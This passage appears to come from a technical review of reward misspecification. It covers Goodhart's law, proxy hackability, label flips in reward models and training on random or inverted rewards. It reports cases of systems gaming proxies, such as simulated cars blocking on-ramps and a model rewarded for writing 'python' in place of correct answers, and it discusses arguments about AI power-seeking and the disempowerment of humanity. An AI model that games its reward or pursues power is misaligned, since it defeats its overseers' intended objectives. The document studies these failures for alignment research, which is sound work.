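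One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always cleans a given room or never does, but it is hackable if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, earns an average of 0.6 from both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic half the time, earns an average of 0.5 from the proxy and 1.5 from the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

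Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions are always hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The reason is easiest to see for policies that can begin with a coin toss. Take a policy that both functions rate best and one that both rate worst, and let a biased coin choose between them. By the true reward, any third policy is as good as a toss with some chance of picking the best policy, say 70%. If the proxy rates the third policy equal to a toss with a 50% chance, then a toss with a 60% chance is better than the third policy according to the proxy and worse according to the true reward. To rule this out, the two functions must agree on the matching chance for every policy, which means they rank all policies identically.

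Looking only at policies that score well on the proxy doesn't make it unhackable. If the set of policies is finite, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition "arguably too strict", because it counts behaviour that the proxy rates low but people would love, such as a dishwashing agent solving climate change, even if the agent is very unlikely to learn it. Calling a proxy hackable means only that it could lead a system astray, not that it will. The definition is too coarse for the question of inversion, because it classes both a proxy with a 0.999 correlation with the true reward and a fully inverted one as "hackable".

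*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) distinguishes reward hacking from optimising an objective that was wrong from the start. Its definition begins with a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. The negative of the true reward doesn't count as a proxy, because its correlation with the true reward is negative.

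In their traffic simulation the true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. With normal driving the two go together. When the researchers optimised the proxy, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps to the highway, so that traffic already on it moved freely while everyone else waited indefinitely. The same thing happened in all five tasks they tried (higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands):

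| Task | Base policy | Proxy optimised freely | Proxy with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −10.2 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.9 | 2.4 | 9.2 |

The penalty lowers the system's reward when it departs from the base policy. With a well-chosen penalty, the same flawed proxies produced systems that beat the base policy in every task. The chatbot figures are the least certain, because a larger reward model was used in place of the true reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that a system optimised enough could hack that model too.

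### How far to push

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why the true reward rises and then falls. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. All possible policies then fill a many-sided solid, and each reward function is a direction in that space. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction from a point inside the solid also raises the true reward. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid and has to continue along it, and this new direction may lower the true reward. If the angle is above 90 degrees, the two rewards are negatively correlated and the first step already lowers the true reward.

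The paper's experiments used small simulated environments, with proxies that ranged from close to the true reward to roughly unrelated to it. This kind of drop occurred 19.3% of the time.

The geometry also provides a rule for when to stop. If designers know the angle is at most θ, they should stop once the proxy's rise per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. The threshold is 44% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. For an unrelated proxy it is 100%, which rules out practically every step. The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against the worst case. It also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle, because if the true angle is larger, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

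In terms of the correlation r, sin θ equals √(1 − r²). The same quantity appears in a guarantee proved by Laidlaw and colleagues:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. The χ² term measures how far behaviour has moved. It is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, averaged over the actions the new policy takes, minus 1. If r is 0.9, the proxy has gained one standard deviation and the average ratio is 2, the true reward has risen by at least 0.63 standard deviations. If the average ratio is 11 instead, the formula gives −0.42, so it no longer guarantees that the true reward has risen. The usual KL penalty depends on the logarithm of these ratios, so it does less to restrain answers that used to be very rare.

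Both results require designers to know how well the proxy correlates with V. For a chatbot, they can only estimate that correlation from people's judgements, which may be wrong in the same way as the proxy.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Another approach ignores the details of training and asks what happens when someone selects the highest scorers from a large pool of candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

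$$M = G + \xi,$$

where G is the true goal and ξ is an error independent of it. If the spread of the error is ε times that of the goal, the correlation between M and G is 1/√(1 + ε²), the same formula as for random drift away from V. What happens under strict selection depends on the error's tail, that is, on how quickly extreme errors become rare.

When both the goal and the error follow a bell curve, stricter selection keeps improving G, even though the correlation within the selected group slowly weakens. If the goal has a maximum and the error has an exponential tail, which is somewhat heavier than a bell curve's, G improves and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further optimisation is useless but harmless. If the error follows a power law, under which huge errors are rare but not negligible, G rises and then falls, which is a strong Goodhart's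 law.

The reversal occurs because, under a power law, raising the minimum error by one unit raises the average error above that minimum by more than one unit. Suppose that a candidate's score is G plus an error, that G lies between 0 and 1, that passing requires a score of at least 11, and that the probability density of an error of size x falls as 1/x⁴. Errors known to exceed x then average 1.5x. A candidate with the best possible G needs an error of at least 10 to pass. Such errors average 15, for an average score of 16. A candidate with the worst possible G needs an error of at least 11. Such errors average 16.5, which is also the average score. Among candidates that pass, those with the worst G therefore score higher on average than those with the best.

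Selecting strongly on an imperfect objective can be unsafe even when it correlates closely with the intended one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, when errors are heavy-tailed, a correlation of 0.9 makes it safe to narrow the candidates to the top 49%, and a correlation of 0.99 to the top 14%. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

However, "strong" does not mean inverted. As selection becomes extreme, G falls back to the average for a randomly chosen candidate, because we can then infer from a huge score only that the error was huge, not whether G is high or low. This agrees with the argument that extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong objective ends in an as-good-as-random direction, and it supports the intuition that an AI that misses its intended objective ends up with one nearly unrelated to it.

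Selection on an imperfect measure can do worse than average only if the measure's error depends on the goal, G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same spread at every level of G, but its tail gets heavier as G gets worse. Stricter selection then lowers G without limit. Something similar could happen if a medical assistant's reward model overrated reassurance. The largest errors would occur for patients with the most alarming symptoms, for whom reassurance is most dangerous.

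Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependent errors more systematically. With bell curves, they found that G keeps increasing even when the error depends on the goal, as long as the goal varies more than the error. They call this a benign Goodhart's law. They reserve "strong" for cases in which G goes to its minimum, and give an example where large errors tend to occur when G is small. A lighter tail makes this example worse. Raising the passing score tenfold divides the expected G by about 100 when the tail's shape parameter is 3, but by about 1,000 when it is 4. A heavy tail is therefore not a sufficient warning sign, because the outcome also depends on where the large errors fall.

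Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong version is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since human preferences leave so many ways for the error to grow. They want a fixed limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The case for caution is reasonable, but the theorems don't establish the default, because we can't tell which version of the law applies without knowing the tail of the error distribution.

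Maier and colleagues also point out that training never fully optimises its objective, because networks, data and computing time are limited, and they see this as a further source of error. It is also a reason not to apply these theorems too literally, since they describe what happens as the measure rises towards its maximum, and real training stops well before that.

### Why unrelated goals compete for resources

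In the budget example, the agent that values only c takes everything because the example gives it control of the whole budget. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a capable agent would try to get that control for itself. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, certain intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

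Thorstad (2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*) objects that this treats several claims as one. Power may be useful for most goals even if most agents don't pursue it, and agents may pursue some power but not enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other things matter too. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would care so little about anything else that they would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment in pursuit of their goals.

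If the agent in the budget example values √c but also gives V a tenth as much weight, it leaves about 1% of the budget for each of a and b, and V is 0.69. If it gives V half as much weight as √c, it leaves a sixth for each, and V is 2.83. But if the agent values every unit of c equally, with no diminishing returns, a weight of one tenth leaves V at just 0.10. A little concern for people may therefore achieve something or almost nothing, depending on whether the agent's other goal can be nearly satisfied.

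Thorstad thinks modern language models will have more than a little, because they understand human values far better than the simple systems in most examples of misspecified rewards. To illustrate this, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer about an imaginary case may differ from its behaviour as an agent under heavy optimisation. Understanding human values also doesn't protect against inversion, because a model would need that understanding to pursue their opposite.

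In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. But the claim often has little predictive value, because one can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

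All of this assumes that the trained system pursues a goal, and training on a reward does not guarantee that it pursues that reward. If it does pursue a goal, the damage depends on how much it controls. Suppose an agent controls only the four units already in c and is able to spend them on harm. An agent that values only c leaves them there, and V stays at 4.00. An inverted agent spends them on harm, and V falls to 2.00. An unrelated objective can therefore do no damage in a system with little power, while an inverted one does damage immediately. With control of all 12 units, the unrelated agent also does damage, lowering V to 0, and the inverted agent lowers it to −3.46.

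## What the structure of reward models says about reversal

Of the places where an objective could be reversed, the reward model is the easiest to examine, because developers train it separately, with a simple formula, on labels that anyone can count. The formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that people prefer A to B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. The score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so when A scores 1.39 points more than B, the odds that people prefer A are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8.

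### What swapped labels do to the score

Take the patient with chest pain again, and suppose that 80% of doctors prefer "call an ambulance" to "wait a week". Some fault then swaps a share e of their recorded choices, which is the flip rate. A record favours the ambulance if a doctor chose the ambulance and the fault left the record alone, or if a doctor chose waiting and the fault swapped it. With p for the true preference, the observed preference is therefore

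$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

| Flip rate e | Observed preference for the ambulance | Score gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.62 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −1.39 |

The last column assumes that the reward model fits the observed preferences exactly. The ambulance stays ahead at flip rates below 0.5, but its margin shrinks as the rate rises. At 0.5 the labels contain no information, and above 0.5 the ranking reverses. At a flip rate of 1 the model learns the original scores with their signs flipped and their magnitudes unchanged, because labels that are all wrong contain as much information as labels that are all right.

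Subtracting ½ from both sides gives another version of the formula:

$$\text{observed} - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

Each independent source of error multiplies the signal by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of labels it swaps. Careless annotators who swap 25% of the labels halve the signal. If a faulty script then swaps another 30% at random, it leaves 40% of that half, or a fifth of the original. More errors of this kind bring the signal closer to zero but can't make it negative, because each factor is positive when e is below half. Chance is also very unlikely to reverse it. If a fault swaps each of 1,000 labels independently with a probability of 25%, the probability that it swaps most of them is less than 1 in 10⁶².

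Reversing a whole reward model takes a single cause that affects most of the labels. Annotators might think that rank 1 means the worst answer, or a script might load two columns in the wrong order. A scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset had a similar effect on a small part of the data, giving top marks to some of the worst answers.

### Experiments with swapped labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly swapped preference labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters on them. They found accuracy largely unaffected until they had swapped 30–40% of the labels, but this understates the loss for some models. With 30% swapped, accuracy was between 79% and 95% of its peak. A model that peaked at 70% and kept 79% of that would score about 55%, while guessing scores 50%.

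The probabilities that the models assigned to the better answers moved towards 0.5 as the swaps increased, as the formula predicts. Shen and colleagues attribute the robustness to growing uncertainty "rather than prediction reversal". They report no results for flip rates above 50%, where the formula predicts reversal. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tested flip rates up to 50%, but on labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. At 50%, which the paper treats as removing the signal altogether, most measures of performance fell.

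Finished language models may be more sensitive to flipped labels than these accuracy figures suggest. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10% increase in flipped labels could lower a trained model's win rate by 30%. One possible reason is that accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher. With a KL penalty weight (β) of 1, a score gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 4, while the gap of 0.62 in the table's second row multiplies them by only 1.9. Random label noise therefore mostly leaves a chatbot closer to the model it started from, unless developers rescale the scores.

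### Wrong labels in real datasets

Real flip rates are hard to measure because the correct labels aren't known. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowd workers about 63% of the time, and that OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The 63% figure implies a flip rate of about 37% for the crowd workers if the researchers were always right, or about 25% for each group if both made independent mistakes equally often.

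Wang and colleagues tried to find the wrong labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained ten reward models on it, shuffling the data differently each time, and averaged the models' scores. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average was higher for the answer the annotator had rejected, even though the models had trained on those labels. As a check, the researchers sorted a separate validation set by how strongly the ten models agreed with each label, and had GPT-4 label it too. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the top group of 500 pairs, 54.4% where the models scored both answers about equally, and 16.4% in the bottom group.

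They also split the training data into tenths in the same way and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than random guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate, and the rest worked well. When they swapped the labels in the two lowest tenths and retrained, those models improved too.

This is the clearest experimental case of a reversed reward model. If GPT-4's judgments are accurate, about 84% of the labels in the bottom validation group are flipped, and a network trained on labels like these learned a reversed rule that generalized to conversations it had never seen. But Wang and colleagues chose these pairs because their labels contradicted the others, and in the full dataset the other pairs outweigh them.

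Correcting such labels also helps in larger experiments. For *RLTHF* (2025), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a reward model on human labels and swapped every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained language models on the original and the corrected labels, and had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare their answers with those of the model they had started from. Correcting the labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports using the same method on a pool of 14 million pairs that its filters had discarded. Adding pairs from this pool with their labels swapped raised the best model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

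Both HH-RLHF studies count a label as "wrong" when a model trained on the same labels disagrees with it, so an unusual but sincere preference counts as an error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports different figures, from a program that flags suspicious labels. The program flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a dataset of human preferences, but only 6% of UltraFeedback, 4% of HelpSteer and 1% of PKU-SafeRLHF. A true flip rate of 48% would leave under 5% of the signal, so the program is probably counting many close calls as mistakes.

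None of these estimates exceeds 50%, so there is no sign that any of these datasets is reversed as a whole. But a dataset with an average below 50% can still be reversed on some topics. Suppose a fault swaps 25% of the labels in a medical dataset. If it swaps them at random, the training signal is half as strong on every topic. If it instead swaps every label on topics that make up a quarter of the dataset, such as children's doses, the reward model learns the opposite ranking on those topics and the right ranking on the rest.

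Recent methods therefore give each pair its own flip rate. Xu, Ye and colleagues estimate it from the length of the two answers, how predictable their text is, and the gap between the scores the model being trained gives them. When the estimate for a pair exceeds 50%, their method trains the model towards the answer the annotator rejected.

Whether content-dependent errors cause reversal depends on which pairs they affect. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tests its method on artificial flips that are more likely when two answers have similar scores, on the reasoning that people mislabel these pairs most often. Such errors do little harm. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user wants help with a running routine. One answer asks what kind of running and the other asks what kind of programme. The ten models scored them 0.0027 points apart,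 so swapping the label would hardly matter. Errors are dangerous when they follow a recognisable feature of the answers, because a network can learn that feature.

### Reward models that score below chance

Style is one such feature. Annotators often like detailed, well-formatted answers, and these are often better, so a reward model can learn to score the formatting. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models still prefer the right answer when the wrong one has a more elaborate style. It contains right and wrong answers to 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. In the easy comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in the hard ones the wrong answer does.

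One example compares scores for explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A correct one-sentence answer scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong and lowered its score to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

The table combines results from Liu and colleagues (first row) and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (the others). Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Easy | Same style | Hard |
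|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B, v0.2 (2024) | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, with swapped pairs (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The model in the first row had the best overall average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested. If its score gaps follow a bell curve, its three figures imply that a more elaborate style shifted the gap about as much as correctness did. On the hard comparisons, it chose the right response 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in programming, so reversing its choices would have given the right response about 70% of the time.

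This is a mild, partial inversion. Nothing suggests that the model had learned to reward errors, and on ordinary comparisons it ranked correct answers higher. But it also rewarded style, and Liu and colleagues built the hard set so that style favoured the wrong answer. A language model trained on its scores could still have the same conflict between style and correctness, because optimisation favours whatever raises the score and good formatting is easier to produce than a correct proof. Liu and colleagues found that reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat produced language models less biased towards style. The evidence that *RM-Bench* scores predict performance on other tasks was weaker, with a correlation of 0.55 that was not statistically significant.

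The 2025 results show that reversal on this test was fixable. Even the smallest of the new models scores above chance, and the improvement came with better-checked preference data rather than larger networks. A low score on a newer benchmark doesn't necessarily indicate reversal either. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model scores 40% on following precise instructions in RewardBench 2, but that benchmark requires picking the best of several answers, so chance is below 50%.

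Other biases remain in the best models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. It added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. If two answers are equally wrong, the one that admits doubt is better, but all five models significantly preferred the confident one, reversing the correct order. Adding the same words to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.

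An experiment on length shows how a correction can reverse a preference. For school mathematics problems, it compared wrong answers with correct ones of similar length, about 170 to 180 words, and with correct ones padded to an average of 477 words. An older model chose correctly far more often when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, chose correctly less often in that case, sometimes ranking a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on *RM-Bench*, where existing corrections raised hard accuracy but lowered easy accuracy.

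Fein and colleagues greatly reduced the biases about length and uncertainty without retraining the network. For example, they averaged the network's internal summaries of hedged answers, did the same for direct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then deleted that component before the final layer computed the score. This method did not work well for sycophancy, or for a tendency to favour or penalise the writing style of particular language models. A single direction in the network can therefore have the wrong sign while the rest are fine, but some faults involve more than one direction.

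The same logic applies to helpfulness and harmlessness. The more helpful answer is usually better, but it may be worse when the request is dangerous. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user asks for a singer's home address, and Wang and colleagues' ten models scored a refusal 9.16 points above an answer that appeared to supply it. A reward model trained only on helpfulness would presumably reverse that order. HH-RLHF protects against this by including comparisons of both kinds, and safety was the top model's best category in Liu and colleagues' tests, at 95.7%.

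### The low end of the ranking

Reversing a reward model's sign turns its lowest-scoring answers into its highest-scoring ones. How dangerous that is depends on which answers score lowest. If a model gave high scores to good answers and similar low scores to all others, reversing its sign would make it reward any answer that wasn't good, even nonsense.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of text, and the vocabularies contain up to about 256,000 of them. One model with 2 billion parameters ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and words for rape and murder, "Hitler" and several slurs at the bottom. Reversing the sign of that model's scores would turn the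 ranking upside down, making it recognisably the opposite of what people value.

A slightly larger model from the same developer had "freedom" at the top, but its bottom entries were mostly fragments of code, such as ".assertFalse". Reversing its sign would mainly reward broken code. Christian and colleagues suggest that the first model's training emphasised harmlessness and the second's helpfulness. If so, training a reward model to recognise harm also makes it more dangerous to reverse.

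Reward models are generally less precise at the low end of their scores than at the high end. In all ten models, most tokens had low scores that were close together, while a few good ones stood out. Christian and colleagues also compared the models with a website where people had ranked about 7,500 things, people and concepts. Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1, averaged 0.29 across the models, which means that, ignoring ties, a model and the human ranking agreed on the order of about 64% of pairs. Among the 100 things that people ranked highest, τ was 0.19, or about 60% of pairs. Among the 100 lowest, it was 0.08, or 54%. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most models ranked it substantially higher. One possible cause is that annotators are asked which of two answers is better, not which is worse.

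Some entries ranked low for bad reasons. People on the website ranked "Black people" about 200th, but the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because unsafe or rejected training examples mention minority groups disproportionately often, so the models learned to penalise the mention itself. This is a real example of the content-dependent error described above, in which the network learns a feature with the wrong sign.

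Results for longer answers also count against the idea that −r is a usable objective. Christian and colleagues used a search algorithm to find strings of about twenty tokens with extreme scores. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the lowest-scoring strings were meaningless fragments of code, which scored around −17, compared with about −9.6 for its lowest-scoring single words on a similar question. A system that maximised −r with no other constraint would therefore move past atrocities and end up producing gibberish.

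The KL penalty prevents this. Suppose, for illustration, that the original language model gives each token of such a string a one-in-a-million chance. The penalty for twenty of these tokens is β × 20 × ln(1,000,000), or about 276β. The gibberish scores only about 7 points higher than a harmful word under the reversed reward, so the penalty outweighs the gain whenever β is above roughly 0.03. With a weaker penalty, the reversed reward would probably produce nonsense instead of plausible but harmful answers.

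## Experiments with random and inverted rewards

When a program checks a model's answers, researchers can set exactly how often it is wrong. Several groups have trained language models on verdicts that were random or reversed. Their experiments are the most direct comparison of an unrelated training signal with an inverted one, although they mostly cover mathematics and programming.

A checker can fail by rejecting right answers or by accepting wrong ones. Youden's index, J, combines the two:

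$$J = \text{share of right answers accepted} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}.$$

A perfect checker has a J of 1, a coin toss has a J of 0, and a checker that accepts only wrong answers has a J of −1. If a fault flips a fraction e of a perfect checker's verdicts, J becomes 1 − 2e, which is the same factor that applies when a fraction e of preference labels are swapped.

### Training on either side of zero

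In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how J affects training with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for this purpose. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. To score each answer, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. It then makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. On average, right answers score J/σ higher than wrong ones.

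Suppose half of a model's answers to a programming problem are right, and compare two checkers:

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20% | 60% |
| J | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| All answers accepted | 55% | 55% |
| Average push on a right answer | +0.70 | −0.10 |
| Average push on a wrong answer | −0.70 | +0.10 |

Checker A makes right answers more common, while Checker B makes wrong answers more common, though a seventh as strongly. Both accept 55% of answers at the start, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate could not tell them apart.

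If p is the share of wrong answers and η the learning rate, then in the simplest version of the model

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, p^2 (1-p)^2.$$

Everything on the right side of the equation except J is positive, so wrong answers disappear over time when J is positive and replace correct ones when it is negative. When J is zero, p changes only by chance. The size of J affects only the speed, and halving it roughly doubles the number of steps needed. This is why Rad and colleagues say that noise changes how fast a model learns but not the outcome.

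They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using about 10,000 Python problems and no KL penalty. They ran the real tests on each program and then changed the verdicts at random, at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. The results are averages of five runs:

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
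|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model stayed roughly where it started when the signal was uninformative, but lost nearly all of its ability when the signal was slightly inverted. The formula implies that a J of −0.1 should act about seven times more slowly than a J of 0.7, yet the model lost 12.6 points in the time that the better checker added 5.8. Rad and colleagues suggest one possible reason for the faster collapse, which is that a failing model may write longer answers. The training software gives no reward to answers that exceed the length limit, even correct ones, which would push J further down.

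In the paper's equations, a KL penalty prevents total collapse. When J is negative, the model's error rate settles between its original level and 100%.

Other experiments are broadly consistent about the direction, but they show that a model can still get worse when J is positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when a fault flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without the fault. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the flip rate was 30%, a J of 0.4. In another study, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less pushed a model below its starting point. A judge with 81% accuracy has a J of 0.62 if it makes both kinds of error equally often.

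A model can't learn to satisfy a coin toss, but it can learn to satisfy other objectives unrelated to correctness, such as a preference for long answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a clean checker. Rewarding an irrelevant word therefore did about as much damage as the inverted reward did in programming, because the model could learn to produce the word.

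### Why random rewards seemed to work

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) appeared to show that the reward hardly mattered when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, rewarding a particular wrong answer to each problem added 24.1, and rewarding answers by coin toss added 21.4. Rewarding any answer in a box, right or wrong, added 13.8.

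Models from other families, Llama and OLMo, improved little or got worse when trained with random or incorrect rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were newer than any of the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score changed by between −0.4 and +4.5 points when it was trained with rewards other than the correct ones.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues now attribute it to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change each token's probability, typically to within 20% of its previous value. A token with a probability of 50% can rise only to 60%, but the limit for a token at 85% would be 102%, so it never takes effect. Random rewards raise and lower probabilities equally often, but because the limit restrains uncommon tokens more than common ones, the model's existing habits get stronger. When the researchers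 removed clipping, the gain did not reliably recur, and performance in separate runs rose or fell by chance.

The habit in this case was writing Python code in its reasoning, which the model did without being able to run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without code.

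These figures can be used to calculate J for a checker that accepts any answer containing Python. Before training, about 80% of the mathematics model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones contained code, giving a J of 0.30. For Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, the shares were 88% and 95%, giving a J of −0.06. The checker would therefore have favoured right answers from the mathematics model but slightly favoured wrong ones from the general model. Shao and colleagues also made the models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Without any training, this raised the mathematics model's score to 64.4% and lowered the general model's from 41.6% to 22.2%. Whether a reward is unrelated to correctness depends on which other features tend to occur in a particular model's correct answers.

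The second explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer test, neither model could reproduce the rest of any problem. They also found that the standard chat format had made Qwen's starting score too low, so part of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the format.

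Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, traced the retrieval of memorised answers to a few of the trained model's middle layers. They could strengthen or suppress this retrieval by scaling particular neurons in those layers. They found no such mechanism in Llama.

The third explanation is that strong models can withstand random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and they also reported gains in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that random rewards do less harm to a model whose answers are mostly right, because it gives few wrong answers for them to reinforce.

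Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that none of these accounts is complete. They used newly generated problems, so memorised test answers cannot be the whole explanation. They applied correct and random rewards to versions of an OLMo model saved at different points in its original training. Early versions learned little even from correct rewards. Later ones learned from correct rewards but hardly from random ones. Once the model had begun a further stage of training on more selective, task-focused data, random rewards sometimes produced large gains too.

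In one experiment, two of these versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, so any difference in their average gains must come from the models themselves. The earlier version, which had produced the answers, gained 0.6 points on average, while the later version gained 4.5. The later version's runs varied enormously, with the best going from 13.5% to 80.0%. The theory predicts some variation when J is zero, because chance then decides the outcome. But when the later version trained on its own answers, it gained 13.7 points on average, which is hard to explain by chance drift alone.

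Another version of the model improved even when the questions were strings of random tokens, as long as the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but on every account the random reward carried no information about which answers were right, and the gain came from something the model could already do. An uninformative signal may therefore strengthen a model's existing tendencies, which in these cases included solving mathematics problems, rather than give it an unrelated objective.

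### A test on new arithmetic

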